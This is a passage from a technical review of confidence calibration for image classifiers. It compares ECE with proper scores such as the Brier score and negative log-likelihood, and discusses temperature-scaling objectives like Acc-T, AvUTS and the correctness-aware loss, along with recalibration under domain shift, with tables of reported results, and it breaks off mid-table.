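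They tried it on a ViT with 10,000 ImageNet images for fitting and 40,000 for testing:

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Negative log-likelihood | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | 85.1% | 9.4% | 0.65 | 0.227 |
| Temperature scaling | 85.1% | 2.6% | 0.57 | 0.220 |
| Isotonic regression | 83.8% | 4.5% | infinite | 0.241 |
| Histogram binning | 82.0% | 5.1% | infinite | 0.272 |
| Same confidence for every image | 85.1% | 0.2% | 1.45 | 0.275 |

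By accuracy and ECE, the useless method is the best of the five. A smooth version of ECE that needs no bins also gives it 0.2%. Only the proper scores reveal the damage, with the negative log-likelihood more than doubling. (The two infinite values arise because binning and isotonic regression can give the true class a probability of zero.)

Chidambaram and Ge found that many well-known papers report mainly ECE and accuracy, which would not expose such a method. They do not dispute those papers' findings, many of which later work has confirmed, but they recommend that new work always report a proper score too. The score must use the full probability vector. Some papers compute a Brier score from the confidence alone, as the squared difference between the confidence and 1 for a correct prediction or 0 for a wrong one. By that formula, a ten-class predictor that is always wrong with confidence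 0.11 would get an excellent score of 0.012, but its full Brier score is 0.90 if the remaining probability is spread evenly.

The AUROC, the usual ranking measure, would also expose the constant confidence. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half, so a constant confidence gives 0.5, the same as guessing. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations for validating image analysis, advises researchers who rank methods by calibration to rank them by discrimination too, meaning how well the outputs separate the classes. Temperature scaling can also change the AUROC, since it can change the order of images by confidence. The AUROC is harder to interpret when a method changes the predicted classes, because the sets of correct and wrong predictions also change.

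### Splitting a proper score

The Brier score registers both faults because it is the sum of a calibration part and a refinement part. Let s be the probability vector for an image, and y the vector with 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Let q be the average of y over all images that receive the same s, so that q contains the true class frequencies in that group. Then, averaging over all images,

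mean of ‖y − s‖² = mean of ‖y − q‖² + mean of ‖q − s‖²

The first term on the right is the refinement error and the second is the calibration error. The equation follows from squaring y − s = (y − q) + (q − s), which gives the two terms on the right plus twice the product (y − q)·(q − s). Within a group, q and s are fixed and y averages to q, so the product averages to zero.

Negative log-likelihood splits in the same way. Its refinement part is the average entropy of q, −Σₖ qₖ log qₖ, and its calibration part is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σₖ qₖ log(qₖ/sₖ). Chidambaram and Ge prove the split for a general family of losses that covers both cases.

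Four hypothetical predictors classify images into ten equally common classes. The first gives every class a probability of 0.1. The second is right on 80% of images but always has a confidence of 0.90, and the third is the same classifier recalibrated to 0.80. The fourth is also right on 80% of images, but its confidence separates easy images from hard ones. On half the images it has a confidence of 0.99 and an accuracy of 99%, and on the other half it has a confidence of 0.61 and an accuracy of 61%. Each predictor divides its remaining probability evenly among the other nine classes, and when it is wrong, each of those nine is equally likely to be the correct class.

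| Predictor | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Calibration part | Refinement part | Negative log-likelihood | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 10% | 0 | 0.900 | 0 | 0.900 | 2.303 | 0.50 |
| Confidence 0.90 | 80% | 0.10 | 0.367 | 0.011 | 0.356 | 0.984 | 0.50 |
| Confidence 0.80 | 80% | 0 | 0.356 | 0 | 0.356 | 0.940 | 0.50 |
| Confidence 0.99 or 0.61 | 80% | 0 | 0.315 | 0 | 0.315 | 0.802 | 0.80 |

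The uniform predictor's Brier score is 0.9² for the true class plus nine times 0.1² for the others, or 0.90. The second predictor gives 0.9 to the class it predicts and 0.1/9 = 0.011 to each of the others. A correct prediction then scores 0.1² + 9 × 0.011² = 0.011, and a wrong one scores 0.9² + 0.989² + 8 × 0.011² = 1.789. Weighted by 0.8 and 0.2, these average 0.367. The same calculation with a confidence of 0.80 gives 0.356.

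ECE ranks the uniform predictor above the classifier with confidence 0.90, even though the classifier is right eight times as often. ECE is also the same for the third and fourth predictors, while the proper scores and AUROC are all better for the fourth. However, removing a calibration error of ten points lowered the Brier score by only 0.011, because the score squares the gaps. A small difference in Brier score between two recalibration methods can therefore correspond to a large difference in ECE.

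The second predictor's squared gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.010, slightly less than its full calibration part of 0.011. Chidambaram and Ge prove that the confidence error, measured this way, never exceeds the error in the full vector.

### Post-hoc improvement and CalArena

With 1,000 classes, hardly any two images receive the same probability vector, so one cannot measure q directly. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *CalArena*, a large comparison of recalibration methods, avoid the problem by comparing each method with the unchanged network. Their main measure is post-hoc improvement, the average loss before recalibration minus the average loss after it:

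Φ = mean of loss(s, y) − mean of loss(g(s), y)

Here g is the recalibration function and the loss is a proper score. They prefer the Brier score because the negative log-likelihood becomes infinite if even one example's true class gets zero probability.

A positive Φ must come from lower calibration error, because a function of s alone cannot lower refinement error. Images that share a vector before recalibration still share one afterwards, so the function can merge groups of images but not split them. Refinement error stays the same if the function keeps distinct vectors distinct, as temperature scaling does, and rises if it merges groups with different class frequencies. For example, if the fourth predictor above gave every image a confidence of 0.80, its accuracy would stay at 80% and its ECE at zero, but its Brier score would rise from 0.315 to 0.356.

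The argument holds for any test distribution, shifted or not, but only for methods that use nothing except the network's probabilities. Some shift-aware methods also use image features, which can separate two images with identical probabilities. Such a method may improve its Brier score on shifted images through better refinement. This still helps the user but does not prove that calibration improved, so ECE is still needed.

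Berta and colleagues ran nearly 2,000 experiments, 41 of them on images. The table gives their average improvements for 20 network-dataset pairs, covering six datasets including CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and retinal scans, and for eight networks on ImageNet. All values are multiplied by 100, and negative values mean the method made things worse.

| Method | Six datasets: Brier | ECE | Accuracy | ImageNet: Brier | ECE | Accuracy |
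|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 4.09 | 8.58 | 0 | 0.32 | 3.20 | 0 |
| Ensemble temperature scaling | 4.06 | 8.58 | 0 | 0.42 | 3.84 | 0 |
| Vector scaling | 4.83 | 8.52 | 0.62 | 0.00 | 2.67 | −0.11 |
| Structured matrix scaling | 5.17 | 8.87 | 0.83 | too slow | too slow | too slow |
| Isotonic regression | 4.16 | 7.28 | 0.16 | −1.46 | 0.80 | −1.01 |
| Histogram binning, equal width | 0.29 | 5.12 | −0.62 | −11.04 | −2.90 | −6.02 |
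| Histogram binning, equal counts | −5.10 | 6.69 | −10.92 | −65.06 | 2.84 | −73.73 |

Matrix scaling overfitted in Guo and colleagues' tests. Structured matrix scaling also fits a full matrix, but adds penalties that depend on the numbers of images and classes. It did best on the six smaller datasets, improving the Brier score by about one point more than temperature scaling. The best method on ImageNet was ensemble temperature scaling, which averages the scaled probabilities with the original ones and a uniform vector. It beat ordinary temperature scaling by only 0.1 points.

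Histogram binning with equal counts shows how far ECE can mislead. On ImageNet, it lowered ECE by almost as much as temperature scaling did, but accuracy fell by 74 points. The likely reason is that the method treats each class separately and uses ten bins, so the top bin for "goldfish" holds a tenth of all images, though only about one image in 1,000 shows a goldfish. Every image in that bin gets a goldfish probability of about 0.01, and each image lands in the top bin of about 100 classes, which the classifier can no longer tell apart. ECE is still low because the classifier's confidence has also dropped, to roughly the level of its accuracy.

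ECE and the Brier score can rank methods differently even when accuracy does not fall. In the 13 image experiments with two classes, a method that averages many different binnings lowered ECE by 3.95 points, the most of all 20 entries, but ranked 17th by Brier score, which it lowered by 0.69 points. Temperature scaling lowered ECE by 2.24 points and the Brier score by 2.81. Berta and colleagues therefore report ECE only as a diagnostic and do not rank methods by it. They caution that their ranking is for the full probability vector and might differ for the confidence alone.

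None of CalArena's image experiments tests calibration under shift. In each one, the calibration and test images come from the same dataset, with no added corruption and no new hospital or camera. A method that does well on this in-distribution data may still fail on shifted images.

### Results for each domain

Pooling several domains before computing ECE can hide large errors. Suppose a classifier gives every image a confidence of 0.80, and is right on 90% of clear images and 70% of foggy ones. On an equal mixture, the accuracy is 80% and the ECE is zero, even though the ECE is 0.10 on each domain separately. The classifier is underconfident on clear images and overconfident on foggy ones, and the two errors cancel when the domains are pooled.

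Yu and colleagues found this pattern on ImageNet-C, treating its 75 corrupted copies and the clean images as 76 domains. They fitted a single temperature for a ResNet-50 on the pooled data, then compared the ECE of each domain with that of the pool. Calibration on the individual domains was much worse than the pooled result suggested. Under the strongest Gaussian noise, for example, the network stayed clearly miscalibrated. In their experiment with clean images and severities 1 and 5, a temperature fitted on the pool lowered the average ECE of those same domains only from 7.4% to 5.8%. For a BiT network, the average barely changed, from 6.9% to 7.0%.

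Yu and colleagues therefore compute the ECE in each domain and average the results. If the domains are of equal size and use the same bins, this average is never lower than the pooled ECE, because pooling can change the ECE only by letting gaps of opposite sign cancel. But part of the increase may be noise, since each domain has fewer images than the pool. The average can also hide a domain where the new method does badly, so a paper should report the ECE for each domain, or at least the worst one. It should also report ID images in a separate row, because a gain under shift may come with a loss on ID images.

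Each comparison also needs a confidence interval, and the bootstrap is a simple way to get one. Each repetition draws a new sample of test images with replacement, computes both methods' scores on it, and records the difference. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. Using the same images for both methods removes much of the chance variation, since an image that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other. On corrupted datasets, the bootstrap should sample original photographs and keep all versions of each together.

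For ECE, such an interval captures only part of the uncertainty because, as Roelofs and colleagues point out, resampling can estimate the variance of a calibration measure but not its bias. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) replaces absolute gaps with squared ones and corrects for the number of images in each bin. In large samples the resulting estimate is approximately normal, so the interval can be calculated directly. Some bias remains for a miscalibrated classifier, and it depends on the number of bins.

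Resampling images also doesn't measure uncertainty about domains outside the test. Estimating how a method would do at a new hospital requires resampling whole hospitals, as Berta and colleagues do with whole datasets where they have enough of them. Three hospitals are too few for a useful interval, however many images each one provides.

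## Choosing the temperature by an accuracy-related objective

Fitting a temperature requires choosing which images to fit it on and which objective to minimise. Accuracy-aware methods change the objective. Negative log-likelihood depends on the probability assigned to the true class, whereas ECE compares confidence with accuracy, so an objective closer to ECE might give a better temperature. But changing the objective adds no information about a shift, so if all the calibration images are clean, even a perfect objective only gives the best temperature for clean images.

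### Matching mean confidence to accuracy

Luo and colleagues proposed the simplest of these objectives, accuracy temperature scaling (Acc-T). It raises or lowers T until the mean confidence on the calibration set equals the accuracy there. In symbols, it minimises

| accuracy − average of p̂(x, T) |

where p̂(x, T) is the confidence for image x at temperature T.

Mean confidence falls steadily as T grows, while accuracy does not change, so the two are equal at exactly one temperature, provided that accuracy lies between 1/K and 1. Golden section search finds this temperature, as it does for the likelihood fit.

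Acc-T uses the labels only to compute the accuracy, so it doesn't need to know which predictions were wrong. For example, T can be fitted from the logits of a hospital's images and the hospital's report that the classifier was right on 83% of them. But any error in the measured accuracy passes directly into the mean confidence. With 100 labelled images and a true accuracy of 70%, the measured accuracy has a standard deviation of 4.6 points.

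The gap that Acc-T closes can never exceed ECE. Splitting the predictions into any set of bins gives

accuracy − mean confidence = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · (acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ))

The absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values, so

| accuracy − mean confidence | ≤ Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)| = ECE

A gap of ten points therefore means ECE is at least ten points. Closing the gap is necessary but not sufficient for an ECE of zero, because underconfident bins can offset overconfident ones. With a single bin, ECE equals the gap, so Acc-T is equivalent to minimising one-bin ECE.

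### Two groups with different margins

An example with two classes shows when Acc-T and the likelihood fit disagree. Let m be the margin between the two logits, and let "correct" be 1 for a right prediction and 0 for a wrong one. With logits m and 0, the earlier condition for the best likelihood becomes

average of m · (correct − confidence) = 0

while the condition for Acc-T is

average of (correct − confidence) = 0

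The two fits differ only in how they weight the images. In the likelihood fit, an image with margin 5 counts five times as much as one with margin 1. If all the margins are equal, as in the earlier two-camera example, both fits give the same temperature.

Now suppose half the images have margin 1 and half have margin 5, and overall accuracy is 0.70. The table compares the case where the network is right more often at the large margin with the case where it is right more often at the small one. Each half is one ECE bin, and T in the "lowest ECE" rows is the value that minimises ECE.

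| Accuracy at margin 1 and 5 | Objective | T | Confidence at margin 1 and 5 | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.8 | No scaling | 1 | 0.73 and 0.99 | 0.16 |
| 0.6 and 0.8 | Acc-T | 3.25 | 0.58 and 0.82 | 0.02 |
| 0.6 and 0.8 | Likelihood | 3.5 | 0.57 and 0.81 | 0.02 |
| 0.6 and 0.8 | Lowest ECE | 3.6 | 0.57 and 0.80 | 0.02 |
| 0.8 and 0.6 | No scaling | 1 | 0.73 and 0.99 | 0.23 |
| 0.8 and 0.6 | Acc-T | 3.25 | 0.58 and 0.82 | 0.22 |
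| 0.8 and 0.6 | Likelihood | 7.9 | 0.53 and 0.65 | 0.16 |
| 0.8 and 0.6 | Lowest ECE | 12.3 | 0.52 and 0.60 | 0.14 |

When large margins go with high accuracy, the choice of objective hardly matters. If the accuracies are swapped, Acc-T gives the same temperature because the overall accuracy is still 0.70. Mean confidence then matches accuracy exactly, but ECE is 0.22, almost as high as without scaling. The likelihood fit raises T to 7.9 because it gives more weight to the images with margin 5, which are the overconfident ones. This puts mean confidence 11 points below accuracy but lowers ECE to 0.16.

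The swapped case is unlikely on familiar images, but a shift could produce it, for example if a new scanner prints a mark that strongly raises the network's score for one class. No single temperature can fix it, because with two classes a larger margin gives higher confidence at any temperature.

### Acc-T on corrupted images

Luo and colleagues tested Acc-T on CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C, with 15 types of corruption. They trained each network on clean images, then split every corrupted set into labelled calibration images and test images. Every temperature they compared was therefore fitted on images with the same corruption as the test images. This included the baseline that minimised negative log-likelihood, which was thus the oracle temperature. The study did not include a standard temperature fitted on clean images.

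Luo and colleagues mainly studied privacy. In their hypothetical scenario, many hospitals each hold a few images and add random noise to any answers they give about them, so that nobody can tell whether a particular patient is in the data. At each step of the search for T, every hospital sends a noisy value of the objective. Luo and colleagues varied the number of hospitals, the number of images per hospital and the strength of the privacy guarantee, and averaged the results for each setting over 500 random splits.

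Across all these settings on ImageNet-C, the median ECE was 2.9% for Acc-T, 6.0% for the likelihood fit and 13.4% without recalibration. Acc-T also had the lowest median on CIFAR-100-C (8.9%, against 15.8% for the likelihood fit) and CIFAR-10-C (8.4%, against 11.6%).

Most of this advantage comes from the noise, which must be large enough to hide the largest change any one image could make to the result. One image can change the sum of (correct − confidence) by at most 1, but its negative log-likelihood has no upper limit. Luo and colleagues used a limit of 10, about the largest value they had seen, so they added ten times as much noise to the likelihood fit. With 100 hospitals, ten images each and a moderate privacy setting, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.085 per image in Acc-T's measured gap and about 0.85 in the likelihood fit. For comparison, temperature scaling improved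 the negative log-likelihood of Chidambaram and Ge's ViT by only 0.08.

An appendix repeats the comparison without privacy noise, at the highest severity. The table lists the average ECE over the 15 corruptions alongside the averages from the private experiments. ECE-T is the temperature that minimises ECE directly.

| Objective | CIFAR-10-C: no noise | Noise | CIFAR-100-C: no noise | Noise | ImageNet-C: no noise | Noise |
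|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | 29.2% | 29.2% | 31.3% | 31.2% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| Likelihood | 4.6% | 16.5% | 6.7% | 16.1% | 1.9% | 6.2% |
| ECE-T | 4.3% | 16.7% | 5.3% | 17.2% | 2.0% | 7.4% |
| Acc-T | 4.0% | 12.0% | 5.4% | 9.7% | 1.9% | 3.3% |

Labelled images from the new domain made by far the largest difference. On CIFAR-10-C without noise, fitting the temperature to them by likelihood cut ECE from 29.2% to 4.6%, and switching to Acc-T cut it by another 0.6 points. The switch reduced ECE by 1.3 points on CIFAR-100-C and did not reduce it on ImageNet-C. Acc-T's advantage on the CIFAR sets was small but consistent, with lower error on 14 of the 15 CIFAR-10 corruptions and all 15 CIFAR-100 corruptions. Luo and colleagues say that without privacy requirements their method performs about as well as methods that use the whole calibration set.

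With noise, Acc-T's advantage over the likelihood fit grew to 3–6 points. Some of the increase in error may come from small calibration sets, because the private experiments included settings with few images. Still, the headline result is mainly evidence that Acc-T tolerates noise well, and it provides little evidence about whether engineers with ordinary access to their data should replace the likelihood objective.

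Results on clean images were also mixed. Acc-T had a lower ECE than the likelihood fit on CIFAR-100 (3.2% against 4.6%), a slightly higher ECE on CIFAR-10 (0.9% against 0.8%) and the same ECE on ImageNet (2.4%). These temperatures were fitted on clean calibration images, so the results don't show how a temperature fitted on corrupted images affects calibration on clean ones.

### Minimising ECE directly

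Minimising ECE on the calibration set seems the obvious choice for anyone who will report ECE on the test set, but Luo and colleagues call the approach surprisingly overlooked. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) presents temperature scaling itself as a search for the T with the lowest ECE on held-out data, so the name "temperature scaling" doesn't identify which objective a study used.

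ECE is harder to minimise than negative log-likelihood because it jumps when a change in T moves confidences across bin edges, and because it can have more than one minimum. In the swapped example above, ECE is lowest (0.14) at T = 12.3, rises to about 0.25 near T = 2, and falls again to 0.20 at T = 0.72. A search that stops at the second minimum would make an overconfident network even more confident. Luo and colleagues write that bins with equal numbers of images guarantee a single minimum, but this example uses two such bins and still has two minima. The safe approach is to compute ECE on a fine grid of temperatures.

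The binned estimate is also noisy, so the temperature that minimizes it is chosen partly by chance. This may be why ECE-T did no better than the likelihood fit on ImageNet-C, even though ECE was the test metric.

Karandikar and colleagues (2021) removed the jumps with soft calibration objectives. In ordinary ECE, each prediction belongs to one bin. In the soft version it belongs partly to every bin, with weights that shrink with distance. For a bin with centre ξ_b, the weight of a prediction with confidence c is proportional to

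exp(−(c − ξ_b)² / τ)

where τ controls how far a prediction spreads. With 15 bins and τ = 0.005, a confidence of 0.73 belongs 44% to the bin centred on 0.70, 41% to the one centred on 0.77, and otherwise almost entirely to their neighbours. A small change in confidence then makes only a small change in the weights. *Uncertainty Aware Training to Improve Deep Learning Model Calibration* (2023), which applies the loss to heart scans, gives it as

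( Σⱼ (|Bⱼ| / n) · |Aⱼ − Rⱼ|ᵖ )^(1/p)

where |Bⱼ| is the number of predictions in bin j, Aⱼ is their accuracy and Rⱼ is their mean confidence. With p = 1 this is the usual ECE formula, and a larger p penalises large gaps more.

Lane explains that soft binning makes the measure differentiable, so developers can use it as a loss when training a network. He reports that results depend little on τ between 0.0001 and 0.01. *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling* (2025) uses soft binning for recalibration after training. It argues that soft bins are a compromise between fixed bins, which give a biased estimate of calibration error, and losses on single predictions, which are too variable because each outcome is either right or wrong. Soft binning may help when the calibration set is small or the recalibration method has many parameters. For a single temperature, a grid search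 already handles the jumps, and soft bins fitted on clean images still measure calibration only on clean images.

### Accuracy against uncertainty

Krishnan and Tickoo (2020), in *Improving model calibration with accuracy versus uncertainty optimization*, start from a different idea. A network should be certain when it is right and uncertain when it is wrong. They measure uncertainty by the entropy of the probability vector, u = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ, which is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes have the same. A prediction is "certain" if its entropy is at or below a threshold. Each prediction then falls into one of four groups, and the score is the share of predictions in the two desirable groups:

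AvU = (n_AC + n_IU) / (n_AC + n_AU + n_IC + n_IU)

The first letter stands for accurate or inaccurate, and the second for certain or uncertain. If 70 of 100 predictions are accurate and certain, 10 are accurate and uncertain, 5 are inaccurate and certain, and 15 are inaccurate and uncertain, the score is 0.85.

The AvUC loss is the negative logarithm of this score:

loss = log(1 + (n_AU + n_IC) / (n_AC + n_IU))

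Whole counts would jump as T changes, so each image contributes a weight based on its confidence p and entropy u.

| Group | Prediction | Entropy | Weight of each image |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC | right | at or below threshold | p · (1 − tanh u) |
| AU | right | above threshold | p · tanh u |
| IC | wrong | at or below threshold | (1 − p) · (1 − tanh u) |
| IU | wrong | above threshold | (1 − p) · tanh u |

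Krishnan and Tickoo also add the loss to a network's training objective. Their recalibration method, AvUTS, differs from standard temperature scaling only in how it chooses T. It sets the threshold halfway between the mean entropy of the unscaled network's correct predictions and that of its incorrect ones on the labelled ID calibration set. It then keeps this threshold fixed and finds the single T that minimises the AvUC loss on the same images.

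The loss gives less weight to a wrong but certain prediction the more confident it is, because the weight contains the factor 1 − p. This is a weakness for calibration. With two classes, a wrong prediction has a weight of 0.165 at confidence 0.6 but only 0.009 at confidence 0.99, if the threshold is high enough for both to count as certain.

The AvUC loss also isn't necessarily lowest where confidence equals accuracy. On the clean images in the earlier camera example, every prediction had margin 4 and accuracy was 0.90, so the right temperature was 1.82. All the unscaled predictions have the same entropy, which becomes the threshold, so at T = 1 they all count as certain and the loss is 0.002. At T = 1.82 they all count as uncertain and the loss is 4.4. As T approaches zero, so does the loss, but confidence approaches 1 while the network is still wrong on a tenth of the images. Real images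 have varied margins, so the fit may not fail this way, but the loss does not guarantee a calibrated result.

Krishnan and Tickoo report these average ECEs for a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, over 16 corruptions at each severity, with severity 0 meaning clean images.

| Severity | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | 4.6% | 9.8% | 13.9% | 18.3% | 23.6% | 31.5% |
| AvUTS | 2.1% | 4.3% | 7.3% | 11.8% | 15.0% | 27.7% |

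AvUTS clearly improves on the unscaled network, but that comparison leaves out ordinary temperature scaling. In the paper's appendix, temperature scaling has an average error of 19.9% at severity 5, almost eight points lower than AvUTS, and the unscaled network has the same 31.5% as before. The AvUTS error nearly doubles between severities 4 and 5, a much steeper rise than the unscaled network's, so the experiment is worth rerunning to check the exact size of the difference.

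On ImageNet, Krishnan and Tickoo found the opposite. They report that, on a ResNet-50, AvUTS has significantly lower calibration error than standard temperature scaling as the corruption grows. This comparison is harder to interpret because they fitted AvUTS on 50,000 images from the ImageNet training set, which the network had already been trained on. A network's predictions are usually more accurate and more confident on its own training images than on new ones.

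AvUTS and standard temperature scaling both divide the same logits by a single number, T, so the gain on ImageNet comes entirely from a different T. Where the standard temperature leaves a network overconfident, a higher T lowers ECE and a lower one raises it. AvUTS therefore almost certainly chose a higher T than the standard one on ImageNet and a lower T on CIFAR-10. An engineer who expects heavy corruption could also raise T, for example by multiplying the standard temperature by 1.2. The AvUC loss would be useful if it reliably found the right increase from clean images, but the CIFAR-10 result is evidence against that.

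Krishnan and Tickoo also applied AvUTS to a Bayesian network, which averages its predictions over many random draws of its weights. At severity 5, AvUTS lowered the network's average ECE from 23.9% to 15.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 11.9% to 8.0% on ImageNet. But on CIFAR-10 it also lowered the AUROC for separating heavily blurred images from clean ones by the network's entropy, from 85.9% to 81.2%. The standard temperature lowered this AUROC about as much, to 81.1%.

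### Correctness-aware calibration

*Optimizing Calibration by Gaining Aware of Prediction Correctness* (2024) starts from what it considers a fault in the likelihood objective, which can favor more confidence in a wrong prediction. In its example, a network gives a photograph of a cat a probability of 0.412 for the true class and 0.455 for a wrong one. Logits of 1.9 for the true class and 2, 0.1 and 0.05 for the others would produce these probabilities. The true class's logit is above the probability-weighted average of 1.70, so lowering T improves the likelihood for this image, but it also makes the wrong prediction more confident. A calibrator fitted by likelihood raised the confidence of the wrong class to 0.538. Such narrow mistakes made up 2% to 8% of the ImageNet validation images.

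The proposed correctness-aware (CA) loss is the average distance between the confidence and 1 for right predictions, or 0 for wrong ones:

loss = average of | confidence − correct |

This target is stricter than calibration, which does not require low confidence on every wrong prediction. The CA loss also rewards separating right predictions from wrong ones.

When a calibrator cannot separate correct from incorrect predictions, the result depends on the distance measure. Take a group of indistinguishable images on which the network is right 80% of the time. With the absolute distance, a confidence of 0.8 gives a loss of 0.32 and a confidence of 1 gives 0.20, so minimising the loss leads to overconfidence. With the squared distance, the losses are 0.16 and 0.20, and the loss is lowest at the calibrated confidence of 0.8. The paper uses the absolute distance in its theory and says it uses the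 ℓ₂ distance in its implementation. For a single number, the two are the same unless the ℓ₂ distance is squared.

To help the calibrator recognise mistakes, the method makes three altered copies of each image: one rotated, one in greyscale and one with its colours changed at random. If the classifier's predictions on the copies disagree, its original prediction is more likely to be wrong. The calibrator, a small neural network, takes the classifier's probabilities on the copies for the four classes that ranked highest on the original image and returns a temperature for that image. The temperature doesn't change the predicted class. The calibrator is trained only on labelled ID images.

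The experiments measure the effects of the new loss and the new inputs separately. The table gives the average ECE over 10 networks for each dataset. "Own scores" means the calibrator receives only the network's output for the original image, and "copies" means it receives the outputs for the altered copies instead. ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that are hard for networks, and ImageNet-R contains images in many artistic styles. ObjectNet shows objects against unusual backgrounds and from unusual angles, and iWildCam contains photographs from wildlife cameras.

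| Method | Clean ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet | iWildCam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | 8.7% | 39.4% | 14.0% | 20.9% | 31.2% | 16.0% |
| Temperature scaling | 9.1% | 29.2% | 6.3% | 8.9% | 19.7% | 6.6% |
| Likelihood, own scores | 5.0% | 41.2% | 19.1% | 14.4% | 32.9% | 8.7% |
| CA loss, own scores | 2.2% | 32.1% | 11.6% | 5.5% | 22.1% | 8.1% |
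| Likelihood, copies | 3.4% | 28.1% | 6.2% | 11.5% | 20.9% | 6.8% |
| CA loss, copies | 4.6% | 20.7% | 4.9% | 4.0% | 10.3% | 7.2% |

Replacing the likelihood objective with the CA loss, while keeping the same calibrator and inputs, lowered ECE on all four shifted ImageNet sets, often by seven points or more. This is the best evidence here that an accuracy-related objective can matter under shift. But the CA loss without the altered copies was worse than ordinary temperature scaling on four of the five shifted sets in the table. The full method was clearly better than temperature scaling on the ImageNet sets and slightly worse on iWildCam.

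However, the temperature scaling baseline looks odd. It raised ECE on clean ImageNet from 8.7% to 9.1%, whereas Guo and colleagues reached about 2% with the same method. If the fitted temperatures were too high for clean images, the baseline would also have done better on the shifted sets than it would with a normal fit. The full method might then have an even larger advantage over a properly fitted baseline, but checking this would require a rerun.

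Two further details weaken the comparison. *Optimizing Calibration by Gaining Aware of Prediction Correctness* reports that the number of classes passed to the calibrator was chosen on the ImageNet-A test set, so the ImageNet-A result is not a clean test. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the calibrators were fitted on the ordinary test images and tested on blurred versions of the same images. The full method's ECE under Gaussian blur was 11.5%, against 35.3% for temperature scaling, but this overlap may have favoured the more flexible method.

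The method also separated right predictions from wrong ones better than temperature scaling did, raising the AUROC from 88.3% to 90.2% on ImageNet-R and from 83.2% to 84.9% on ImageNet-Sketch. With the CA loss but no altered copies, the AUROC was lower than with temperature scaling on both sets, so the improvement depended on the extra information in the copies. The added computing time was modest. Fitting on ImageNet took 583 seconds instead of 32, and each prediction took 2.33 milliseconds instead of 1.63.

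Another experiment kept the calibrator and the altered copies but replaced the CA loss with DCA, which is based on the gap between mean confidence and accuracy. This is close to the objective of Acc-T, but uses ID calibration images instead of labelled shifted ones. ECE was 32.1% on ImageNet-A, 10.0% on ImageNet-R, 17.5% on ImageNet-Sketch and 25.3% on ObjectNet, higher than with ordinary temperature scaling on all four. Accuracy on clean photographs is the wrong target for drawings because the same networks classify drawings less accurately.

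## Recalibrating with labelled shifted or artificially corrupted images

Labelled images from the target domain, where the classifier will be used, provide information about the shift that changing the objective cannot. The simplest way to use them is to repeat the standard temperature fit on them. Engineers without such labels can use labelled images from other domains or create shifted images by adding noise to clean ones.

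### Refitting the temperature on target images

A temperature fitted on labelled target images differs from the oracle temperature only by sampling error. Luo and colleagues' experiments showed how much refitting can help on corrupted images, and Gong, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Calibration for Domain Generalization under Covariate Shift*, found that it also helps when visual style changes. They used the four styles of Office-Home and the six of DomainNet, which range from quick drawings to photographs. Replacing a temperature fitted on the training style with one fitted on the target style lowered average ECE on the target style from 10.5% to 3.9% on Office-Home and from 16.9% to 2.0% on DomainNet. The Office-Home refits used only a fifth of each style's images, roughly 490 to 890.

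The new temperature is usually higher than the old one. *PseudoCal* (2023) explains that lowering T improves the likelihood for correct predictions, while raising T improves it for wrong ones (though narrow mistakes can be exceptions, as in the cat example above). A shift that produces more wrong predictions therefore tends to raise the best T.

The two-camera example shows how many labels the refit needs. The right temperature there is T = m / L, where m is the margin and L = log(a / (1 − a)) is the log-odds of a correct prediction. With n labels, the measured accuracy has a standard deviation of √(a(1 − a)/n). Since L changes by 1 / (a(1 − a)) per unit of accuracy, the standard deviation of T is approximately

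m / (L² · √(n · a(1 − a)))

For the worse camera, with m = 3 and a = 0.70, the typical error in the fitted T is 9.1/√n. The correct T is 3.54, and the fitted value typically misses it by about 0.9 with 100 labels and 0.2 with 1,600. Halving the error takes four times as many labels.

An error of 0.9 in T does limited harm. In this example, the confidence after the refit equals the measured accuracy, so the average error in confidence would be about 7 percentage points with 25 labels, 4 points with 100 and 1 point with 1,600. The standard temperature left an error of 14 points.

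Experiments on familiar data also suggest that recalibration can work well with a few hundred labels. In *Auditing Routing Entropy as an Uncertainty Signal in Attention-Residual Transformers* (2026), temperatures fitted for one CIFAR-10 network on random subsets of a calibration set gave an ECE of 1.1% with 5,000 images and 2.4% with 250. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026), which studies a model that does not classify images, reports that temperature scaling gave an ECE of 8.9% with 10 labelled items in each group and 7.8% with 320. Platt scaling, which fits an offset as well as a multiplier, had a lower ECE than temperature scaling from 40 items per group and reached 4.6% with 320. Temperature scaling is therefore a sensible choice when labels are few, but it soon stops benefiting from more of them.

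Using the refitted temperature on ID images too makes the classifier underconfident on them, by 14 points in the camera example. If the system records which camera or scanner produced each image, engineers can avoid this by keeping one temperature per source. Otherwise they must accept a single compromise temperature or predict the temperature from the image itself.

### Borrowing labels from other domains

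Gong and colleagues also tested the case where labelled images come from several domains, but not from the target. In each Office-Home experiment, they trained a ResNet-18 on one domain, fitted the recalibration on two others and tested on the fourth. For DomainNet, they trained on two domains, fitted the recalibration on three and tested on one. Their simplest method fits a single temperature on all the calibration domains together.

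The other methods divide the calibration set into eight or nine groups of images with similar features, the numbers that the network computes just before its last layer. Each group gets its own temperature. A test image gets the temperature of the nearest group, or one predicted by a linear regression on the group averages.

| Temperature fitted on | Office-Home: ECE | DomainNet: ECE |
|---|---|---|
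| Nothing (no recalibration) | 8.7% | 17.0% |
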